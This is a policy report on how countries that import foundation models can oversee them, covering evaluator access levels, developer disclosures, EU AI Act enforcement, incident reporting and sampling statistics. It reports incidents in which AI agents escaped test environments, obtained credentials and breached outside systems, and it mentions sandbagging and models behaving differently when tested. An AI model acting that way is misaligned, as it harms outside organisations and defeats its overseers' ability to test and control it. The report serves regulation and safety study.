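# Post-market safety oversight of imported foundation models a regulator cannot inspect

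## What an importing country needs to know about a foreign model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, such as drafting text, writing software, interpreting images and operating a computer. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Developers in the United States and China build most of the capable models, and other countries import them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the two groups producer states and dependent states, and estimate that producer states account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems.

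Post-market oversight is the supervision of a product once people are buying or using it. An authority tests the product, collects reports of harm, and orders a correction or withdrawal if it finds one necessary. Drug and medical device regulators have long done this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) used the US Food and Drug Administration as its example. The agency can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will, and companies must report failures and adverse effects to a central registry. The paper proposed similar duties for everyone in the AI supply chain, including a duty to suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. It did not cover the international side of the question, which is where an importing country's difficulty lies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026)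 describes how states that host no frontier developer must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what this report calls a foundation model. It defines such a model by how developers train it (on a large amount of data, with the model learning from the data itself), by the range of tasks it can perform competently, and by whether it can be integrated into other products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers both a model downloaded as a file and one used through a paid connection to a server on another continent.

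### What the developer keeps and what the customer gets

A foundation model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that its developers write out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a model as a network of connected nodes in which each connection has a strength, called a weight. During initial training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The finished weights determine how the model responds to an input. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company has good reason to keep its weights private. Even a regulator that had the weights could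 not settle every safety question, because researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly.

Customers buy a system, meaning one or more models with other software around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web search and content filters. Some of the added software serves as safeguards, which are measures that restrict users' access to a model's abilities. These include input and output filters and account controls. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also a safeguard.

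Most customers never receive the weights. They use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. A company can therefore sell a model in a country where it has no staff, office or server. For example, invoices that Australia's Department of Finance released under freedom-of-information law show that OpenAI, LLC, at an address in San Francisco, charged US$20 for a monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription and added 10 per cent Australian goods and services tax. A consumption tax evidently reaches such a sale, which qualifies what Schwab and colleagues say about taxation, but collecting the tax does not let the government inspect the model.

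*Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI at the point of use, states that a national regulator has direct authority over the deployers, users and licensees on its territory but none outside it. The regulator's rules bind a foreign provider only if it sells or operates there.

### Four ways a foreign model reaches a country

How a regulator can use that authority depends on how the model is supplied. In the simplest case, a foreign developer runs a closed model on servers abroad and keeps the weights to itself. The developer can monitor use, fix a fault for all customers at once, and change or withdraw the model without consulting anyone in the importing country. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic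 ones, and it switched both models off worldwide. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, firms and public bodies in allied countries got no notice and had no redress under their contracts.

Often the foreign model sits inside a local product, such as a company's customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, so the regulator can deal directly with the deployer. *Beyond Training* lists seven mechanisms that a national regulator can mandate directly, including request tracing, output filtering, rate limits and an off-switch. These all act on how a model is used and reveal nothing about its training. The deployer, itself a customer, may also know little about the training. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how knowledge is divided along this chain. The host, which runs the model on its servers, can know which applications use it. The application provider can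 see how people use its own product. A rejected job applicant may feel the effect without knowing that a model was involved. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, governments mostly could not say whether their own courts or utility companies were using AI.

A regulator can hold an open-weight model itself, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them in the importing country. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets, mostly weights); at one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes, too much for an office computer to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and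 that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A regulator that finds a fault may therefore have to find every local copy that matters, rather than contact one company as it could with a closed model.

Companies also run unreleased models internally, for testing and for their own work, and those models can act on systems elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had run several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of them was an internal prototype, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hijacked a German wiki site, which OpenAI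 confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent also accessed an Australian government health-statistics portal, as Compton reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026). The company took months to disclose it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the Hugging Face intrusion as a model "going rogue". They argue that the models pursued the task they had been given, and that the people who disabled safeguards and isolated the test badly were at fault. They seem right about who was responsible, but their account does little to reassure a foreign regulator, who could have inspected neither the model nor the test environment. Post-market law is also hard to apply to such cases, because there is no sale to trigger a duty.

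### Five claims to check

However a foreign model is imported, a regulator would want to check claims about five things: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it tends to behave, whether it has changed, and what harm it has done. Each requires different evidence, and a good answer on one can mislead the regulator about another.

Capability means the tasks a model can perform, and how well, under specified conditions. The conditions matter because a model rarely shows its full ability at the first request. Testers have to draw it out with better prompts, tools, more computing time and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. A low score can therefore result from a weak model, a weak test or a safeguard that blocked the answer. From outside, a model that withholds an answer about a dangerous pathogen may look much like one that cannot produce it.

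The claim that a model's safeguards hold means that they withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. One reliable bypass disproves the claim, but failed attempts, however many, show only that those particular attempts did not work.

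Propensity is how a model tends to behave when nobody is pushing it, and alignment concerns whether that behavior is in line with human intentions and values. A more capable model is not necessarily better or worse behaved. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot, in its release notes for Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when an instruction is ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. A buyer would want to know how often this happens in different kinds of work and in the local language. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and may act differently in each, which weakens tests of propensity in particular.

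Any finding on these points can go out of date, because developers keep training models after release, connect them to new sources of information, and adjust the software around them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this surrounding software can alter performance considerably even when the underlying model stays the same. They also warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the version outside testers examined is no longer the one on sale. A regulator therefore needs some way to tell whether a test report from March still describes the product in September.

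Whether a model has caused harm is the one question that laboratory work cannot settle. To answer it, a regulator needs reports from hospitals, employers, users and people who never chose to use the model, with enough detail to trace each event to its cause. Stein and Dunlop include near-misses and slower effects, such as a loss of trust in news during an election. These are harder to attribute to any one model, and harder still to attribute to its developer abroad.

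### What an invited evaluator receives, and what a regulator can buy

How far anyone can check these claims depends on access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time. Their scheme covers tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is most relevant to checking what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

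AL1 access is black-box, meaning the evaluator can send requests and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The evaluator also gets things that no customer does, such as a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering. AL2 is grey-box. It adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible piece of text, and it lets the evaluator retrain the model on chosen data. AL3 is white-box and gives full access to the internals, including activations (the signals passing through the network as it works) and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the result).

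The table sets these levels beside the position of a regulator who simply buys a closed model.

| Position | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the public product | Requests through the app or commercial API, with safeguards on and limits on volume | Whatever the developer publishes | None before release; afterwards, as long as the product is on sale |
| AL1 | Requests before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics excluded from training data and dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); statements about internal tests; design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
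| AL2 | Adds retraining on chosen data, control over how the model selects its words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds settings for tools and data connections; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets, and full access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

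Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as within reach of leading companies today. When the paper was written, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed models. Evaluators often get less than even AL1 calls for. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but it includes details of filter design that Charnock and colleagues class elsewhere in the paper as "substantial". The levels are a proposal based on public information about what companies have provided, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

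The ordinary importing regulator has less access than AL1 because it has no invitation and buys the product on the same terms as anyone else. Charnock and colleagues describe this position as no external access before deployment, and name two handicaps that persist after release: safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and usage limits may prevent a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. Some developers sell some forms of deeper access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers can retrain for their own needs through an API. However, the developer sets the terms of that retraining, whereas AL2 specifies that retraining be unfiltered.

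Buying access has some advantages that the scheme does not show. To find out whether safeguards hold, a regulator should test the product its citizens use, including its filters, and a subscription provides that product. The regulator can also keep testing for months, provided it can tell when the model has changed. Researchers disagree about how much outputs alone can establish, but a purchased account lets a regulator collect them without asking the developer's permission.

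A regulator has more access to an open-weight model than information about it. It can examine activations and gradients, retrain the model, and keep an unchanging copy for years, which amounts to AL3 access on the model side. But its information may be no better than any other customer's, since the weights come without the developer's internal test reports and usually without the training data. A regulator abroad cannot buy or download an internal model that never goes on sale, and will hear of it from the developer, from whoever was harmed, or, as with the German wiki, from the press.

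## What foreign developers disclose, and what the law can make them disclose

A regulator that cannot inspect a model can still read what its developer publishes about it, whether by choice or because a law requires it. Developers hand over more only to an authority that can compel them, and few importing countries have one. Regulators in the other countries rely on public documents that they can only partly verify.

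### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the company names the dangers it watches for and says what it will do if a model comes close to one. OpenAI counts system cards among the foundations of its governance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The other foundations listed in the report include testing before release, a network of red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) and a published specification of intended behaviour.

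These documents are useful to a regulator abroad because they are free and can include results that no customer could obtain, such as scores from a version of the model without refusal training. They also name particular tests, which a regulator with a paid account can try to repeat.

The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Outside evaluators take part on the developer's terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance in a test. It also said it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, quotes both remarks and concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate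 underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. A regulator that knows of such a test only second-hand is even less able to judge the results.

A developer's statement tends to be more credible when it does not serve the developer's interest. Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous is probably true, because it does the company no commercial good. An assurance that a model passed a safety test is only as reliable as the test, which the model card may describe in a single paragraph. If a card does not mention a risk, the company may have looked and found nothing, or may not have looked. A card also goes out of date once the developer changes the model.

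### What twenty importing jurisdictions require

Existing trackers of AI law mostly list the instruments each country has and give little detail on what they require, so Schwab and colleagues went through the law provision by provision. Their sample covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fall below the frontier on estimated computing power.

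Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and pending bills for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. The survey excludes defence, national security, companies' voluntary commitments and anything adopted after 30 July. When the researchers completed a search and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used Anthropic's Claude to propose much of the coding, checked each entry against the original text, and had outside experts review the results for every jurisdiction.

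The search found 382 provisions in 101 instruments and confirmed 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments impose duties without defining general-purpose AI or any equivalent.

Evaluation is the area closest to a foreign regulator's problem. Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions on it, but only six of the provisions are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which the company or agency tests what it has built or adopted, and thirty allow an independent third party to do the testing. Some allow either. Most provisions that name a kind of test do not define what counts as passing it. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear twice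 in the whole sample. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in a single framework from New South Wales.

A country can also require risk assessments without any regulator seeing the results. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the outcome with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that can test models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The national safety institutes have no enforcement powers, and the British one tests models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues see the problem as a lack of authority more than of skill, and argue that a government could fix it by changing an existing body's mandate. That seems right for findings about a local deployer. To act on findings about a foreign developer, the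 government would still need some leverage, such as a market the developer does not want to lose.

The survey contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its chapter on evaluation lists two binding provisions that apply to them: Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act of 2025. The contradiction concerns only evaluation. The survey consistently describes Korean developers as bound by duties to manage and assess risk, which fall on "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and deployers. The survey alone is therefore good evidence that Korea has a binding duty to assess risk, but not that it has a binding duty to test.

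Korea's special class of advanced models is also narrow. It covers only models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train and that meet both a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside Korea's class but be presumed to fall into the EU's strictest class.

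The survey is a working paper, and it records what texts require, not whether anyone complies. It counts each section of a law as one record regardless of its strength, so a high count indicates a lot of drafting but not necessarily strong requirements. The four areas also derive partly from the EU's own Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

### A four-part test for incident reporting

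A duty to report serious incidents could give a regulator information that no system card contains. Schwab and colleagues argue that the law must specify who receives the report, what event triggers the duty, when the report is due and what happens to someone who fails to report. If any of these is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. A duty to report "promptly", for instance, sets no date on which a company is clearly in breach. The EU's data-protection rules include all four elements, since they require companies to report a personal data breach to a named authority within 72 hours and provide for fines if they don't.

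Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany. The researchers found 27 provisions in the other ten, and 19 of them state no consequence. Three state both a period and a consequence. Two are in EU law: Article 73 of the AI Act, and a related provision added by the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act. The third is a Brazilian resolution that applies only to the courts' own use of AI. The table applies the test to six of the duties Schwab and colleagues describe.

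| Duty | Addressee | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities; the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | Graduated schedule | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Office | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Brazil, judicial Resolution 615 | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Corrective order |
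| India, CERT-In guidelines | National cyber-incident team | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted attacks | Six hours | None stated |
| India, 2026 rules for online intermediaries | The appropriate authority | Material involving an offence that another law makes reportable | None stated | Loss of legal immunity |
| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that may escalate into systemic risk | "Immediately" | None stated |

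Article 55(1)(c), which applies to developers of the most capable models, fails the test because it sets no fixed period for reporting. Still, no other jurisdiction in the sample has a similar provision. Outside the EU, no binding rule now in force requires a developer to report a serious incident.

Several countries borrow a reporting channel from finance, cybersecurity or data protection. This is quick because the regulator already supervises the firms, and they know where to send reports. But the borrowed duty keeps its original triggers, so it may never apply if a model gives thousands of people dangerous advice without leaking data, interrupting a service or causing a suspicious payment. Unlike most, India's national AI guidelines deliberately attach no penalty to reporting, in the hope that companies will come forward. That may bring in more reports from local firms, but it gives foreign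 developers no particular reason to send any.

In every jurisdiction, each company reports only on what it controls. No provision requires an authority to combine reports from different developers, so a fault common to several models could appear as unrelated events.

### The EU as an importer with legal powers

The EU, like Japan and Kenya, has no frontier developer by the survey's definition, so it imports its frontier models. Unlike them, it has a law that binds foreign developers who supply its market. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes attacking them in tests, but developers may do this work themselves. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the procedures in far more detail, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid.

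Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act allow the European Commission, through its AI Office, to check what developers tell it. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose. Article 93 covers remedies, from reducing a risk to taking a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

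The Act was vague about access, mentioning only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the detail. The Commission must first adopt a decision that specifies the components it wants, the technical means and a time limit. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

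The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's activity. Otherwise, as Uuk explained in comments on the draft, a company could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. On paper, the Commission's access is at least AL3, the deepest level in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues.

Independent experts may carry out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that the draft did not require these experts to declare conflicts of interest. The adopted regulation requires a declaration, so comments on the draft may have had some effect. It does not include his proposal to let the Commission order interim measures at any stage. The power to keep a model off the market in an emergency, on a preliminary finding of a breach, still applies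 only before formal proceedings begin. Uuk also requested access to a version of the model without safeguards. The article on access does not expressly provide for this, although its reference to employees' access may cover it.

For countries outside the EU, the rules on secrecy matter more. Uuk pointed out that the draft did not provide for publishing evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) summarizes the final text and lists rules on confidentiality but none on publication. The regulation also bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets that it obtains for its proceedings. An evaluation in Brussels could therefore cover most of what a Kenyan or Peruvian regulator wants to know about a model without either regulator seeing the results.

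### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, notes that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their Article 55 duties. More than thirty companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The copyright and transparency requests especially targeted companies that had not published the summaries of training content that the Act requires. Anyone can read published summaries, so enforcing this requirement could directly benefit other importing countries.

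A reply to the AI Office is better evidence than a system card in one respect, because a company that answers with half-truths risks a fine, but the reply is still the company's account of itself. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

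The incidents of summer 2026 gave the Commission a more specific reason to ask. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the first incident. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an article whose web address indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post. Article 55(1)(c) sets no fixed period for reporting, so it would be hard to say whether such a notice was late.

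In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It may have had legal reasons, but an importing authority needs to know which versions are available in its market before it can recall any.

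In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is one of the few times an authority has compared voluntary disclosures with what it needed to know. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

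By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In these two cases, at least, the Commission has not yet tested its power to demand weights and infrastructure.

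The legal basis is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents took place during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment as an open question. If it does not, even the best-equipped importer has no authority over a model before release, when outsiders know least about it.

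### What American state laws let outsiders read

Some of the most useful disclosure duties for an importing country come from the developer's home jurisdiction. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first US state law for frontier model developers. It defines frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois requires audits from 2028.

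A regulator in Lagos can read a published framework on the same day as a regulator in Sacramento, and can hold the company to what it says. The law makes the framework somewhat more reliable than a voluntary one, because the company can no longer stop publishing it. Incident reports are less accessible, because companies must report them but need not publish them. A foreign government would depend on American officials to pass them on, and would have no grounds for complaint if they did not. Audits could provide the independent check that system cards lack, but they would help a foreign regulator only if it could see the findings.

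Gomez and colleagues compared the Californian and EU duties in a 2026 paper that Schwab and colleagues cite. They found that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's Act. An event could therefore be reportable in one place and not in the other. They also found no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. These gaps will limit what importing countries can learn from home-state reports.

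### Asking as a customer

A government that has no legal power over a developer can still refuse to buy from it. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI in the survey, but its 2026 guideline on government procurement of generative AI sets some of the survey's firmest requirements. Suppliers must satisfy check sheets covering conformity and testing, and the guideline requires verification before a system goes into use and after every major update to the model. The checks after updates address a weakness of system cards, which describe a model only as it was at release.

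The guideline applies only to those who sell to the government, and courts would not enforce it. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies nevertheless take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Companies may be less compliant in other countries. A country with a smaller public budget, or whose ministries have less influence over suppliers, might copy the check sheets and find that the developer leaves them to a local reseller who does not know the answers.

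Financial supervisors have similar power over the firms they license. Guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance is not a statute, but a bank that ignores it puts its licence at risk. The bank has to get the information from the developer, and a large bank may well have more success than a small country's AI regulator. But the review covers security, and a supplier with well-protected servers can still sell a model that behaves badly.

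### Whether importing countries should regulate models at all

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI and leave its development alone. As Schwab and colleagues present his case, the EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to regulate development from outside, and it has faltered through repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. International agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. Rules with effects abroad also worked best when few people were paying attention, and many people now pay attention to AI. Leicht adds that these countries are losing ground economically because they absorb AI's disruption and capture few of its gains. On this view, trying to constrain frontier developers from outside was never likely to achieve much and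 is now counterproductive.

Schwab and colleagues don't tell countries what to enact, but they give reasons not to ignore the model. Developers' training choices determine some dangers, which every product built on the model inherits. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, wherever someone makes the images. A regulator who looks at one application at a time may miss the common cause. Schwab and colleagues also observe that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends, since most of their rules concern procurement, platforms, public administration and supervised firms. The remaining dispute is whether to add any rules that reach the developer.

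Events since August partly support each side. The Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which fits Leicht's account of delay, but it did not delay the powers over model developers. The Commission has used the mildest of those powers, and both American companies replied. It has not yet taken the steps that would show whether it is willing to act when doing so is politically risky.

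The EU also has a market that developers want to keep, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if Chile or Nigeria enacted the same articles. A smaller country would probably do better to start with deployers and purchasing, as Leicht advises, and to add a modest duty on developers to answer questions about incidents on its territory. Such a duty would be easy to enact, and the regulator would learn something even from a refusal to answer. A full system of model evaluation that no foreign company felt obliged to join would use up scarce staff.

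Smaller importing countries may also be able to rely on the EU's powers. Iradukunda, in a 2025 paper that Schwab and colleagues draw on, suggests that a country keep its own database of serious incidents, sort them by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office, which can then question the developer. The AI Office would gain evidence from languages and markets it does not monitor. Iradukunda warns, however, that the stronger partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and the methods. The country would also depend on the AI Office having time to act, and Iradukunda describes the office as under-resourced for its existing work.

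### European safety for everyone, or European paperwork for Europeans

Countries without enforcement powers may hope that EU rules will protect them anyway. Something like this happened with data protection, where companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to meet EU standards and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect.

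Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI will follow the same course. Building the model is the expensive part, and the model can be identical in every market, but risk assessments, disclosures and other documents can vary by market at little cost. A developer could give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph allows for an exception where the rules require changes to a frontier model itself, provided the EU specifies them early enough to influence how companies build it.

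Iradukunda takes the opposite view. The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model throughout, and a separate model for each market would be costly. Companies that sign the Code would therefore apply it worldwide.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each fits some safety measures better than others. Refusal training changes the weights, so it reaches every country where a company serves the same weights. Input filters, account checks and monitoring for misuse run on the company's servers, and the company could set them differently for each country. Documents are the easiest to restrict by country. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for what developers train into a model and Christoph's for what they write about it, with server-side safeguards in between. Schwab and colleagues report no measurements of what companies actually do for either argument.

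An importing regulator could gather some evidence of its own by sending the same requests through a European account and a local one and comparing the refusals. A consistent difference would be a reason to question the developer. If the regulator found none, it would have some assurance about the safeguards it had tested, but it would still not know what the developer had told EU regulators about the model.

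## What can be inferred statistically from a model's answers

When a regulator compares refusals through two accounts, it counts the bad answers to a sample of requests and uses them to draw a conclusion about requests it never sent. A single answer with working instructions for a poison proves that the model, in that version and behind those safeguards, can produce such instructions, but even after a thousand refusals, the next request might still produce them.

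A model can answer the same request differently each time, since most models generate words partly at random, so a tester who asks only once can miss harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

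Good answers are still informative. They cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but they limit how high it can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently from the same population. Each request has a 1 − p chance of a good answer, so the chance that all n answers are good is (1 − p)^n. By convention, that result is implausible if its chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n good answers out of n become implausible when p exceeds about 3/n.

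After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when n is above about 30. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of n trials with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the model is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

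Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also recommends it over counting spontaneous reports when a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale. A small trial gives a high upper bound even for a very rare effect, so the result can look alarming when the true rate is far lower.

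The table applies the rule to a model that handles five million conversations a day, counting one answer per conversation.

| Trials | Upper bound if all are clean | Failures a day at that bound | Chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | Almost certain |

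The last column gives the probability, 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, that n independent trials reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers. With 3,000 trials, which is a large test by most standards, the tester will probably miss the fault. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A model that failed at that rate and gave five million answers a day would still fail about five times a day. A regulator might accept five rude replies a day but not five sets of usable instructions for a weapon.

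### When the grader is wrong

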